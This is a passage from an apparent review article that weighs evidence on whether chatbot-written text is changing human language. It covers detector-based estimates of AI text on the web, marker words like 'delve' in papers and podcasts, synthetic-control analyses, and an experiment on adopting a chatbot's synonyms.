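They measured f on snapshots from before 2022, when nearly every flag must have been a mistake. As a check, they ran a newer commercial detector on 20,100 of those pages. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. To measure s, they used collections of text known to come from models. They left out one collection because Open Pangram had been trained on similar texts from the same source. Including it would have raised s to 89.9% and lowered the estimates by about a fifth.

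In their full statistical model, the error rates can differ by language, and f can also vary with page length and type of site. Using 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026, they estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The estimate is 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

That narrow interval depends on the model's assumptions, some of which are doubtful. The detector caught only 36.3% of model-written examples in non-English text, and those examples all came from models of around 2023. If it actually caught half of the model-written pages on the web, the 17.0% estimate would fall to about 12%.

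Visokay and colleagues also ran a second detector on English pages. It had caught 36% to 73% of the model-written text in test collections, but their fitted model implies that it barely beat chance on web pages. The English estimate therefore depends almost entirely on Open Pangram, which may also perform worse on web pages than on test collections.

### Why the two estimates differ

The 10% figure covers only English pages, while the 24% figure also includes other languages. For English pages alone, the gap is wider, at 10% against 32.8%.

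Correcting for missed pages explains only part of the gap between Pew's 10% and 32.8%. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of the pages in Pew's samples from before ChatGPT. If it wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages and catches 72.5% of model-written ones, the corrected figure would be about 13%. For the corrected figure to reach 32.8%, the detector would have to be catching fewer than three in ten model-written pages.

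The two teams used the detector differently. They set different cut-offs, and Pew's lower rate of false flags (1%, against 4.5% for Visokay and colleagues) suggests that its cut-off was stricter in practice. Visokay and colleagues also extracted the main text of each page and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of it. Pew used the plain text that Common Crawl stores, which often includes menus and footers. These differences could plausibly explain much of the gap, but nobody has run both procedures on the same pages.

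The disagreement is far too large for anyone trying to measure human usage. Even on American government sites, where model-written text is rare, Pew's figure is around 1% and the corrected one is 5.8%. Suppose the word from the first example now appeared there 20 times per million. Human usage would have risen by 82% if *a* were 1%, but fallen by 15% if *a* were 6%.

The correction also uses an estimate of f that comes mostly from old human text. If people have started to write more like models, the detector will mistakenly flag more human text. Raising f from 4.5% to 8% in the earlier example would lower the corrected share from 33% to 29%. Visokay and colleagues allow the error rates to shift once after 2021, but researchers can't clearly distinguish such a shift from a change in p using web pages whose authors are unknown.

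An ageing baseline also produced the false signal of 15.1% that Ren and colleagues found in human abstracts. They later compared estimates of how much model use in abstracts had grown since 2020. Detectors that used 2020 abstracts as their examples of human writing gave an increase more than three times as large as a detector that also learned from unlabelled text from the year being measured.

### Marker words on the web

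Bestvater and colleagues also counted several features that models favour. The table gives rates per 10,000 words, averaged over January to June of each year. The word list has 27 entries, from "delve" and "tapestry" to ordinary words such as "key" and "significant".

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas (before the last item in a list) | 34.0 | 46.3 | 48.4 | 55.5 |
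| Listed words | 11.9 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

All of these pages date from after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, so the series has no earlier baseline and can't show a break at that point. The pages in the first column were also at most seven months old, so that sample may contain more news and blog posts than the later ones.

Model-written text could account for the whole rise in dashes. If people still used 5.8 dashes per 10,000 words and models wrote 35% of the 2026 text, models would need to use about 21 per 10,000 to produce the rise, less than four times the human rate. If models used that many but wrote only 25% of the text, the human rate would have risen by about 36%.

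The listed words had doubled in frequency by early 2024 and then levelled off, although the share of flagged pages kept growing. If m and h had stayed constant, the frequency should have kept rising too. Newer models may have used the words less, or people may have begun to avoid them.

### Filtering out model-written text

Another method is to discard every text that a detector flags and study the rest, but this also removes the human writing the researcher is looking for. Detectors classify text by style, so they also flag writing by people who have adopted a model's style.

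Style can change a detector's score even when the author and the content stay the same. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares 135,389 academic documents before and after a professional service edited them. Editing raised scores on some detectors and lowered them on others, and heavier editing was associated with larger shifts. For 7 of the 13 detectors, the shift was large enough to matter in practice.

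Suppose 1,000 people each write a text without a model's help, and 100 of them have taken up a model's style. A detector of model-written text wrongly flags 60 of those 100 texts and 9 of the other 900. After the researcher removes the flagged texts, 40 of the remaining 931 are in the new style, so the researcher concludes that about 4% of people have changed, when the true figure is 10%.

If the sample also includes 500 model-written texts and the detector misses 50 of them, the researcher keeps 981 texts, 90 of them in the model's style, and gets 9%. This is close to the true figure only because the two errors happen to cancel. A filtered figure can be too low or too high, so researchers can't safely treat it as a minimum or a maximum.

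Ren and colleagues used filtering to compare human writing before and after chatbots. They took 200 abstracts from 2020 and 1,000 from 2025, all from arXiv's artificial intelligence section, and split them into sentences. They trained five detectors on model rewrites of 2025 abstracts and on real 2025 abstracts of unknown authorship. They kept a 2025 sentence only if the detectors' average probability that a human wrote it exceeded 90%.

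GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then drew up 256 features of style and 256 of content and labelled the sentences with them. For each set, Ren and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell 2020 sentences from 2025 ones and tested it on abstracts left out of its training data. The content classifier scored 0.752, against 0.5 for guessing. Sentences from 2025 were more often about AI agents and step-by-step reasoning, and those from 2020 about reinforcement learning and self-driving cars.

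The style classifier scored only 0.549. Many of the differences it had learned disappeared or reversed in the new abstracts. For example, verbs such as "demonstrate" and "validate" were more common in 2025 in the training half but less common in 2025 in the test half. Among the sentences that passed the filter, change in topic clearly outweighed any convergence towards model style.

However, the filter kept only 38% of the sentences from 2025 (just under 3,000 of about 7,800). Unless models wrote nearly all the rest, it also removed many human sentences, and it was most likely to remove those that sounded most like a model. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may hide some change in style and treat the low score as a lower bound. Single sentences also contain little evidence of style. The result makes a wholesale change in AI researchers' own prose unlikely, but the filter could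 easily have removed the signs of a moderate one.

### Marker words in the same paper

How often marker words appear together can help distinguish model-written text from changed human usage, even when each word's average rate is the same in both cases. For example, people might use each of two marker words, independently, in 2% of papers. If models then write 10% of all papers and use each word, independently, in half of theirs, each word will appear in 6.8% of all papers, and 37% of the papers with one word will also contain the other. If every author instead became slightly more likely to use each word, still independently, each could also appear in 6.8% of papers, but only 6.8% of the papers with one would contain the other.

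Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, looked for such clusters in 2.4 million complete biomedical papers. The share of papers with a form of "delve" that also contained a form of "underscore" rose from 7.5% in 2022 to 59.3% in 2024. The correlation between how often papers used "underscore" and "pivotal" rose from 0.032 to 0.449.

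The share of papers with "delve" that also contain "underscore" rose from 7.5% in 2022 to 59.3% in 2024, partly because "underscore" became more common overall, rising from about 3.6% of papers to 20%. A paper with "delve" was about twice as likely as the average paper to contain "underscore" in 2022, and about three times as likely in 2024. The link between the two words grew stronger, but much less than the jump from 7.5% to 59.3% suggests.

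Some of the clustering also comes from how Kousha and Thelwall chose their 12 terms. They took seven from earlier studies and added the other five partly because these appeared alongside the first seven. This doesn't affect "delve", "underscore" or "pivotal", which were all among the first seven.

Clustering fits model use better than a small, even change across all authors, but authors might not adopt the words evenly. Someone who reads chatbot answers all day could pick up "delve", "underscore" and "pivotal" together and then use all three without a model's help. Kousha and Thelwall accept that their data can't distinguish between generated text, edited text and a wider change in style.

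*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) uses the uneven spread of marker words across papers to estimate the share written with model assistance. Saad and Ting counted 38 marker words in each of 207,111 astronomy papers and treated the papers as a mixture of assisted and unassisted ones. They took the unassisted rate from papers published before 2020 and the assisted rate from 392 papers whose authors declared that they had used a model. The declared papers used marker words at 2.6 to 6.8 times the earlier rate, but neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift" at only 1.05 to 1.2 times, so the increase in marker words does seem to reflect something specific to model use.

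Saad and Ting estimate that 54% of papers in 2025 had a model's help, plus or minus eight points of statistical error. A larger uncertainty is how often astronomers would now use the marker words without a model, which can't be measured even with 200,000 complete papers. Saad and Ting tried three assumptions about this rate and got estimates from 54% to 80%. With other changes to the method, the estimate fell as low as 36%.

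The excess of marker words in assisted papers also fell by more than half between 2023 and 2026. A researcher who kept m at its 2023 value would subtract too much for model use in 2026 and could miss real uptake by human writers.

### Edited text

Almost all of the astronomy papers that declare model use mention help with grammar, clarity or language, not whole model-written passages. Such editing makes *a*, the share of text that comes from models, harder to define, because a model may have changed only a few words in a paragraph. In the first example, 10% of the text came from models that used a word 200 times per million. If models had instead edited 20% of the text and raised the word's rate there to 105 per million, the observed rate would still be 29 per million.

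Editing also leaves a different trace from generation. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared about 45,000 human and model-generated texts with 273,420 model-edited versions of human texts, using 14 features such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. A simple classifier using these features scored 0.97 at telling human texts from generated ones, but only 0.80 at telling them from edited ones.

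Generated texts had a much more varied vocabulary than human ones, while editing increased variety only slightly. The largest effect of editing was to lower the proportion of content words, such as nouns and verbs, and raise that of grammatical words. This is hard to reconcile with Miletić and Falk's finding that the grammatical words "the" and "of" became rarer in passages GPT-3.5 had polished. The models and prompts differed, so editing may have no single typical effect.

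In a test by Shan and colleagues, Open Pangram, the detector that Pew used, distinguished model-edited text from human text with a score of 0.97. The test probably favored the detector, because the editing prompts came from the research that produced it. Open Pangram also did better when a model had changed more of the text. In a test by Visokay and colleagues, it flagged 94% of texts that people had written together with a model, but the model had typically produced about three-quarters of each text.

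A model's light edit, such as changing "examines" to "delves into", gives a detector much less evidence than a fully model-written text. If the detector misses the edit, the researcher will count "delves" as the author's own word. Unscripted speech largely avoids this problem.

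## Evidence from unscripted speech

A rise in marker words in spontaneous speech is much better evidence that people have adopted them than the same rise in papers or web pages, because a podcast guest who says "let's delve into that" mid-conversation can't be pasting text from a model.

Prepared speech doesn't have this advantage, because the speaker may be reading out text that a chatbot wrote. British politicians and journalists have noticed more parliamentary speeches beginning with "I rise to speak", and some of them blame chatbots, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*.

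### What can still leak in

The two main studies of speech use conversational podcasts, which also contain some scripted material. Hosts read out introductions and advertisements, and they may write their questions with a chatbot's help. Anderson and colleagues found mid-episode advertisements very hard to remove, though they judge that scripted segments are only a small part of each episode. Guests also quote written text, and people talking about AI may mention "delve" as an example of how chatbots write.

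A change in transcription software can create a false trend. Yakura and colleagues noticed that "um" became unnaturally frequent in YouTube's own transcripts from about May 2020, probably because YouTube had switched to software that writes fillers down. They therefore transcribed every recording with the same speech-recognition model. It gets about 5% of words wrong on common English test recordings, but the errors should be similar before and after ChatGPT's release. Anderson and colleagues used a podcast's published transcripts where they existed, so their counts could have been affected if a show changed how it prepared its transcripts.

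Some marker words are also names. A search for "swift" also finds Taylor Swift, a programming language, a banking network and a NASA telescope. Yakura and colleagues had a language model check each use of a marker word and discard those with the wrong meaning.

The July 2026 version of their study began with 1.4 million English-language episodes published since January 2017. Software checked ten minutes from the middle of each episode, and the 931,450 episodes with at least two speakers and four exchanges in that excerpt were kept. Dialogue can also be scripted, so three assistants rated 399 episodes for spontaneity, judging by hesitations, repetitions and fillers. A classifier trained on these ratings scored every episode from 1 (clearly scripted) to 4 (clearly spontaneous). The 824,634 episodes that scored above 3 form the main sample. The classifier was about 90% accurate at that threshold.

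However, both filters check only the middle of an episode, while the word counts cover all of it. The basic measure is the share of episodes that contain a word at least once, so an episode counts even if the word appears only in a scripted line such as "Today we delve into the history of sleep". Suppose that 4% of episodes contained "delve" before ChatGPT, and that hosts then read out chatbot-written introductions containing it in 2% of episodes. The share would rise to 5.9%, an increase of 48%, even if nobody said "delve" more often in conversation. Counting words only in the middle of each episode would show how much scripted introductions affect the results.

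### The GPT score

To decide which words to follow, Yakura and colleagues had three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo) edit scientific abstracts, using prompts such as "Please polish this text". If h is the share of original abstracts that contain a word, and m is the share of edited versions that do, then

GPT score = ln[m/(1 − m)] − ln[h/(1 − h)]

A word found in 1 of 1,000 originals and 52 of 1,000 edited versions has a score of about 4, which means editing multiplied its odds of appearing by about 55. "Delve" scores slightly above 4, the highest of any word. Nobody knows which models and prompts people used most, so the published score is the median from 1,000 random mixes of them.

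The main test uses the 36 words that rank highest by this score, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase". They are the top 1% of the 3,535 words tracked in science and technology podcasts. Because the score depends on how models change abstracts, a word can't make the list just by becoming popular in podcasts. When Yakura and colleagues ignored the score and looked for the clearest changes of any kind, they found "pandemic" and "vaccine" falling, and "gpu" and "python" rising alongside "delve". Chatbots' word preferences can't explain the rise of "gpu" or "python", whose scores are near the middle of the range.

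### A counterfactual for "delve"

Yakura and colleagues used synthetic control to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. This method builds a counterfactual from a weighted mix of unaffected series that together matched the affected one before the event. Researchers have used it to study California's tobacco control programme, using a mix of other states to estimate what would have happened without it. Yakura and colleagues used a mix of other words to make the same kind of estimate for "delve".

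They first excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", since people might be replacing them with "delve". They also excluded words that ChatGPT strongly favoured or avoided. From the rest, they took the 100 words whose frequency had been closest to that of "delve" over the six years before the release. They then chose non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the mix follow "delve" as closely as possible. The resulting mix is 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma" and 11% "Mars", and six other words make up the rest.

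This is an odd collection, and the method assumes that words which moved together for six years would have kept moving together. "Dose" is a doubtful choice, because people probably said it less once vaccines were in the news less. But even if "dose" fell by 30%, the whole mix would fall by only about 6%.

The table compares how many episodes contained "delve" with the number predicted by the control, averaged over months 13 to 18 after ChatGPT's release.

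| Podcasts | Difference from the control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | +22% to +63% |
| Education | +32% | −5% to +75% |
| Business | +31% | 0% to +67% |
| All categories | +9% | −15% to +32% |
| Sports | −7% | −40% to +41% |

Only the result for science and technology is clear. Yakura and colleagues also see signs of the word spreading in the sample of all categories, but +9% with such a wide interval is very weak evidence. The sports estimate is negative but just as uncertain, because its interval includes a rise nearly as large as the one in science.

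In the Worldcrunch interview *Do You Speak ChatGPTese*, the researchers said that even religious podcasts now use "delve" far more than before. This overstates their evidence, because in an earlier version of the study the rise in religious podcasts was not significant against its control (p = 0.29). They later left the category out because few of its episodes contained real dialogue.

The rise of "delve" in science and technology shows doesn't depend on a few heavy users. After Yakura and colleagues removed the ten shows that used the word most, its rate per word spoken still rose about 1.5-fold. Longer episodes can't explain the rise either, because the rate is per word.

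### Testing other words and other dates

A synthetic control can drift away from the word it is supposed to match even if ChatGPT had no effect on that word. To see how often this happens, Yakura and colleagues ran a placebo test, giving each of the 100 control words its own synthetic control and treating the word as if ChatGPT had affected it. For each word, they divided the average squared gap between the word and its control after ChatGPT's release by the average before it. The ratio for "delve" was 4.18, higher than for any of the 100 control words. Ranking first out of 101 gives a p-value of 1/101, or 0.010, the lowest the test can produce. Three of four alternative versions gave p-values of 0.050 or below. The fourth gave 0.091, the lowest possible with the ten control words it used.

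They then fitted a regression to the gap between each of the 36 words and its control, allowing the slope to change at ChatGPT's release. The slope increased for 28 words. For 13 of these, the whole 95% interval was above zero, whereas chance alone should produce about one. But the regression treats each month's error as independent of the last, which can make the intervals too narrow.

A further test avoids that problem by comparing the 36 words with random sets from the same podcasts. The average change in slope for the 36 words was equivalent to about 7% faster growth a year. When Yakura and colleagues shuffled the GPT scores among all the words, the average for the top 1% rarely exceeded 3%. Removing "delve" made little difference. So model-favoured words did gain as a group, but the typical gain was much smaller than 44%.

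For the second placebo test, Yakura and colleagues shifted the assumed release date one month at a time. For each date, they measured the average change in slope for the 36 words between the 24 months before and the 18 months after. For 28 of these false dates, the later period ended before ChatGPT existed. The real date gave a larger change than any of the 28, for a p-value of 1/29, or 0.034.

This second test is weaker than it looks. The 28 later periods overlap and together cover only about 45 months, enough for two separate 18-month periods. The synthetic controls also appear to have been the original ones, fitted to all six years before the real release, so they would follow the marker words more closely at the false dates than after the real one. The comparison with random sets of words doesn't have this problem, because the fitted period ends on the same day for every word.

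Yakura and colleagues also applied the method to 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. Use of "delve" rose, again with a p-value of 0.010, and "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" also became more common. Most such talks are prepared, so speakers may have been reading text written by a chatbot. "Comprehend" and "swift" are not among the twelve clearest rises in the podcasts, which is consistent with scripts explaining part of the increase in talks.

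### Seventeen podcasts

Anderson and colleagues studied a much smaller collection of 22.1 million words from 17 popular podcasts on science and technology. They took equal numbers of episodes from each show before and after 2022, mostly from 2019–2021 and 2023–2025. Of the 34 marker words they took from earlier studies, 20 occurred in the podcasts, but "underscore" did not. For comparison, they counted 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve".

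They averaged the change in the logarithm of each word's frequency, giving more weight to more common words, up to a limit. The average change was 0.210 for the marker words, a rise in frequency of about 23%, and 0.033 for the synonyms, which was not significantly different from zero.

Both averages are probably a little too high, because the later half of the collection contains more words than the earlier half and the averages seem to come from raw counts, which aren't adjusted for this. Recalculating from the published rates per million words gives about 0.15 for the marker words, a rise of 16%. The same correction would put the synonyms just below zero. The marker words' rise is still statistically significant, and the gap between the two groups is unchanged.

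The mix of speakers also shifted. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about 21% of the words before 2022 and 31% afterwards, because its episodes became longer. If people on that show used marker words twice as often as people on the others, the shift alone would raise the overall rate by 8%, about half of the corrected increase. Comparing each show only with its own earlier episodes would remove this effect.

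The 37% rise in "align" may reflect only talk about AI, but this is a smaller concern, because leaving the word out lowers the corrected average just from about 0.15 to 0.14.

### Comparing the studies word by word

The table shows nine words that both studies tracked. The middle column refers to the twelve words with the clearest increases in slope in science and technology podcasts.

| Word | Among the twelve clearest rises (Yakura and colleagues)? | Change in rate (Anderson and colleagues) |
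|---|---|---|
| surpass | Yes | +141% (significant) |
| boast | Yes | +140% (significant) |
| meticulous | Yes | +126% |
| delve | Yes | +47% |
| intricate | No | +47% |
| showcase | Yes | +6% |
| comprehend | No | +3% |
| crucial | Yes | −25% (significant) |
| groundbreaking | Yes | −41% |

The two studies' figures agree well for "surpass" and "boast". Their figures for "delve" are also similar, although one study compares the word with a control and the other with its own earlier rate. The smaller study's 47% increase for "delve" is a rise from about 32 uses to 50, too few to rule out chance. Its counts for "meticulous", which rose from about 5 to 12, are also too small to rule out chance.

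Chance is a less convincing explanation for "crucial", which fell from about 208 uses to 167. The studies may disagree because Yakura and colleagues measured a change in slope relative to other words, while Anderson and colleagues compared average rates. Suppose people used a word 20, 19 and 18 times per million words in 2019, 2020 and 2021, then 17 times in 2022 and every year after that. Its average would fall from 19 to 17 between the two periods, but its slope would rise from −1 to 0. If the control words kept falling, Yakura and colleagues' regression would record a gain.

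The studies also cover different periods. The regression stops in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, whereas the smaller study runs into 2025, when some marker words had already become less popular. A handful of well-known shows may also not follow the same trend as thousands of smaller ones. Use of "realm", which is not among the 36 words, fell significantly in the 17 podcasts, by 18%, although earlier studies of writing had treated the word as typical of chatbots.

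### Did models cause the rise?

Synthetic control works only if ChatGPT didn't affect the control words. Yakura and colleagues accept that they can't rule out that ChatGPT changed how often people say "convey" or "arc". They reply that the difference between favoured and neutral words would still reflect ChatGPT's preferences. That is a reasonable defence of the effect's direction, but not of its size. If ChatGPT had lowered the use of the control words by 10%, the true effect on "delve" would be about 30% instead of 44%.

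A broader shift in style is harder to rule out. Podcasts may have become more polished after 2022, with new hosts who prefer formal words. The median show in the larger study contributes only five episodes, too few to follow the same speakers over time. A move towards formal verbs wouldn't change how often people say "arc" or "Mars", and the method deliberately leaves out the near-synonyms it might affect. The smaller study compares the same shows over time, and its synonyms include formal words such as "investigate". A general shift towards formal language should have made those synonyms more common too, but on average their use hardly changed.

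Podcast hosts and guests are also unusual because they choose to speak in public and may try hard to sound articulate. Anderson and colleagues deliberately chose speakers likely to have met AI-generated language, and don't expect the same result in, for example, rural sermons. Neither study recorded how much any speaker used chatbots, and both cover only English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* found that AI-associated words rose in most of its languages, but it studied news writing, where journalists can paste in chatbot text.

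The main analysis attributes the change to OpenAI's models, which is fair for the period when GPT-3.5 was the free default. Later years will be harder to study this way because people now use chatbots from several companies, and GPT-5 uses "delve" slightly less often than human authors do.

Some podcasts now have no human speakers. On one day in April 2026, the Podcast Index, the catalogue behind the larger study, labelled 45.7% of new shows as potentially made by AI, according to Podnews' *More new AI-generated podcasts than human ones*. Livewire's *Top Podcast Hosting Companies by Episode Share (March 2026)* (2026) reported a marked increase in November 2025 in podcasts made entirely with text-to-speech software. A show with two synthetic voices could pass a test for dialogue, and perhaps a test for spontaneity if the voices imitate hesitations. These shows came too late to explain a rise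 in 2023 and early 2024, but they would contaminate the data if the series were continued.

Researchers differ in how much confidence they place in the podcast evidence. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), a review, describes the two studies as finding the same convergence. That summary is generous, because the studies disagree about "crucial" and Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open. Han treats the larger study as preliminary support for some of the steps by which models could influence speakers. Juzek, who worked on the smaller study, told the Reuters Institute that causality is "really hard to show". Both Juzek and Rudnicka think models are probably speeding up changes already under way.

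Yakura and colleagues address the possibility that ChatGPT sped up an existing fashion for "delve" with the test of other dates, and with an experiment in which they randomly assigned the words that a chatbot used with each participant. The test of other dates can't rule this out, because usage would still have changed direction at ChatGPT's release. But the possibility isn't really an objection to the claim that models influenced speech. The synthetic control already follows the earlier trend, so the 44% estimates the increase beyond that trend. If people said "delve" in those extra episodes because they had met it in chatbot text, that is uptake, even if the word was slowly becoming fashionable anyway.

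## How people take up a model's words and when they avoid them

A podcast guest who reads "delve" in chatbot answers and later says it aloud is doing something linguists have long studied as language contact. Thomason (2001), in *Can rules be borrowed?*, treats contact as a source of a change if the change would have been less likely without it. The synthetic control for "delve" was an attempt to apply this counterfactual definition to chatbots.

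Contact can also change how often people use a form they already have. Thomason describes a speaker of Montana Salish, an endangered language of the north-western United States, who thought Thomason wanted "Englishy" translations. The speaker used a sentence pattern that resembles English but that Salish speakers normally use only for special purposes, such as signalling a change of subject. If many speakers did this routinely, the language would change without gaining a new pattern. The rise of "delve" is a change of this kind, since the word was in English long before ChatGPT.

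### What contact research predicts

Thomason and the linguist Terrence Kaufman ranked borrowing on a five-level scale, quoted in hellog (2014), a Japanese blog on the history of English. In casual contact, people borrow only content words, and specialised or unusual words come before basic ones. With slightly more contact, they also borrow conjunctions and other function words, along with a little grammar. Larger structural changes need even more intense contact. If contact with chatbots works the same way, people should pick up "delve" and "meticulous" before they change how they build sentences.

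Finding that words change before grammar could help separate uptake from pasting, because a pasted paragraph contains both the model's words and its grammar. In AI abstracts, "underscore" was far above its earlier trend in 2023 and 2024, while Hubarava and Ineichen found no significant departure in sentence depth. This looks like words changing before grammar, but a chatbot that polishes a draft may replace words and leave most of the sentence structure alone, which would produce the same pattern without any uptake. Speech would be a better test, but both podcast studies counted only words.

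The order also applies only to fluent speakers. Thomason explains that people who are still learning a language mostly carry over sounds and sentence patterns from their first language, and words to a lesser extent. Someone who learns English largely from a chatbot might well acquire its grammar and vocabulary together.

Contact research also predicts that more exposure leads to more uptake. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) compares second-language learners' spoken conversations with human partners and with an AI. The AI introduced an average of 79.6 new words, and the human partners 36.4. Learners adopted a larger share of the human partners' new words (16.2%, against 9.3% for the AI's). After adjustment for how many new words learners heard and how much they spoke, the difference between partners was not significant (p = 0.062). Learners adopted about one more word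 for every ten new words they heard, so the amount of input predicted uptake better than the kind of partner did. The learners were trying to improve their English, though, and fluent speakers have less reason to adopt new words.

The podcast data show a similar gradient. In science and technology shows, Yakura and colleagues found that growth sped up by about 7% a year for the 1% of words that ChatGPT favoured most, 6% for the top 2%, 3.5% for the top 5% and 1% for the whole vocabulary. The GPT score measures how strongly ChatGPT favours a word rather than how often people have met it, so this isn't quite a test of exposure.

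Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become correspondingly rarer in the podcasts, but some did in written abstracts. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "is" and "are", which ChatGPT tends to remove, kept declining on arXiv through 2024. The contrast fits the idea that chatbot editing accounts for much of the change in abstracts, since editing removes words as well as adding them. Someone who has only picked up "delve" need not stop using any word common enough for researchers to notice the decline.

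A third effect of contact is levelling. When people from different dialect areas mix, as in a new town, rare and local forms tend to disappear and everyone's speech becomes more alike. Millions of people using the same model might level their language in a similar way. Kosch and colleagues found that CHI conference papers used a more varied vocabulary in 2024–2026 than in 2021–2023, by 18.9% on a measure that allows for length. But this is variety within each paper, which could rise even if authors were all adding the same words.

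Kosch and colleagues therefore also measured how much phrasing papers share. They repeatedly drew 25 papers from each year and calculated the percentage of distinct four-word sequences that appeared in at least two of them. This percentage averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, stayed between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The increase was small, began before ChatGPT and disappeared when chatbot use was probably at its highest, so it is weak evidence of levelling at best.

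Thomason warns that suitable conditions make a change possible but never guarantee it. If one word that models favour fails to spread, researchers can therefore conclude little about whether contact with models can change language. They need to compare many words that models favour to different degrees.

### A source without a community

People often adopt a way of speaking to fit in with the group that uses it. A model has no such group for users to join, but some may imitate its wording because they find it educated or authoritative.

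A chatbot also talks to millions of people at once. Yakura and colleagues simulated the possible effect in a network where people copy their contacts' word choices but one member never changes its own. That member's word spread much further when the member was a hub with many connections than when it was a randomly placed speaker. The hub's word also reached people with no direct link to it. The simulation shows how a word could spread to people who never use chatbots, but not how often this happens.

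Updates can also change a model's habits abruptly. Yakura and colleagues had successive OpenAI models revise arXiv abstracts and measured the change in the odds that an abstract contained "delve". GPT-3.5 Turbo multiplied the odds by about 380, GPT-4 Turbo by 100 and GPT-4o by 40. GPT-5 multiplied them by 0.7, so it used the word less often than the human authors had. It would be surprising for a whole country to drop a favourite word within three years.

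Han treats a model as an influence on the language people encounter, not as another speaker. Han writes the probability of encountering a form f as P(f | E), where E is a speaker's surroundings, including the people they talk to and what they read. Once a model supplies some of that language, the probability becomes P(f | E, M).

Suppose people use "delve into" rather than its alternatives 5% of the time and a chatbot uses it 60% of the time. Someone who gets a fifth of their reading from the chatbot will see it in 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16% of cases. If an update cuts the chatbot's rate to 4%, the figure falls to 4.8%. Neither figure determines how often the reader will use the phrase, because in Han's account people still select from what they encounter.

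Han distinguishes three possible outcomes. People may adopt a form without attaching any special meaning to it. They may adopt it and then drop it when it becomes conspicuous, or existing habits may keep them from adopting it at all. Since these outcomes cover a rise, a fall and no change in a form's use, the general account is hard to refute. Han therefore adds four predictions and describes the evidence that would count against each.

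| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The more strongly a model favours a form, the more people take it up | No such relationship among people with known exposure |
| When a new version changes its preferences, people follow after a delay | People change first, or exposed groups don't change |
| Where a model's language is less varied than people's, exposure makes people more alike | Favoured forms spread, but people remain as varied as before |
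| Forms that people recognise as AI-like level off, decline or survive only in some settings | Recognition makes no difference once exposure is taken into account |

The gradient in the podcasts supports the first prediction, but the CHI papers give little support to the third. Neither is a direct test, because nobody recorded how much the speakers or authors had used chatbots.

### An experiment with a chatbot's synonyms

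Accommodation is speakers' tendency to adjust their language towards that of the person or system they are talking with. If one person keeps calling a cup a mug, the other will often start doing so too. Yakura and colleagues tested experimentally whether people keep using a chatbot's word after the conversation ends.

Researchers recruited 500 people online and analysed results from 496. Each participant played 12 rounds of a picture game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. In each round, the chatbot described one of six pictures and the participant tried to pick it out. After learning whether the guess was right, the participant described the correct picture aloud.

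The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which words to use. They had prepared 18 pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", "fix" and "repair", and "glossy" and "shiny". For each participant, the chatbot used only one word, chosen at random, from each of nine pairs, and it used that word four times. Some people therefore saw "mug" and others "cup", so a general preference for "cup" can't explain the results.

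After the game, participants spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles. They then described new pictures aloud, without the chatbot, for someone who might play the game later. Finally, they labeled pictures by choosing between the two words in each pair.

| Stage | Chatbot's word | Other word |
|---|---|---|
| During the game | 61% | 17% |
| New pictures, after the puzzles | 58% | 23% |
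| Choosing a label | 63% | 37% |

The first two rows don't add up to 100% because a speaker could use both words or neither. The effect appeared for nouns, verbs and adjectives. When the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's language, only 15 people (3%) mentioned its word choice.

This is good evidence that people can carry a chatbot's word into later speech, usually without noticing. Fashion can't explain why people who happened to get the "mug" chatbot said "mug" more often, whereas "delve" in the podcast data may have been coming into fashion anyway.

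However, the delay was only three minutes of puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone still preferred "mug" the next day. Participants had also said many of the chatbot's words during the game, so they may partly have been repeating their own descriptions. And they had reason to keep the words that had worked, since they were describing the new pictures for a future player of the same game. In the label task, which is closer to a test of general preference, participants chose the chatbot's word 13 percentage points more often than chance, a much smaller effect than the 35-point gap in the spoken descriptions.

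Ordinary synonyms are also easy to adopt. Nearly every English speaker knows both "mug" and "cup", and choosing one over the other reveals little about the speaker. "Delve" is rarer and more formal, so speakers may worry that using it sounds pretentious. Participants also met each word four times in quick succession, from a partner that never used the alternative. Nobody encounters "delve" that intensively in normal chatbot use, though regular users may encounter it at a lower rate for years.

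No group played the game with a human partner, so the experiment can't show whether people copy chatbots more or less than they copy each other. Yakura and colleagues describe the effect as similar in size to effects found in studies of human dialogue, but those studies used different procedures.

### Accommodation in real conversations

How much people copy a partner's language can depend on whether they think the partner is a machine. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) discusses earlier experiments in which people reused a computer's words more than a human partner's, and links this to their belief that computers were limited. For example, someone who thinks a machine knows only the word "mug" has a good reason to use it. People have less reason to do this with modern chatbots. In one recent spoken experiment, people copied their partner's sentence structure less when they believed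 the partner was artificial.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, looked at real conversations between users and ChatGPT in eight languages, with up to 5,000 conversations in each. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The measure compares how often someone uses a feature straight after their partner has used it with how often they use it overall:

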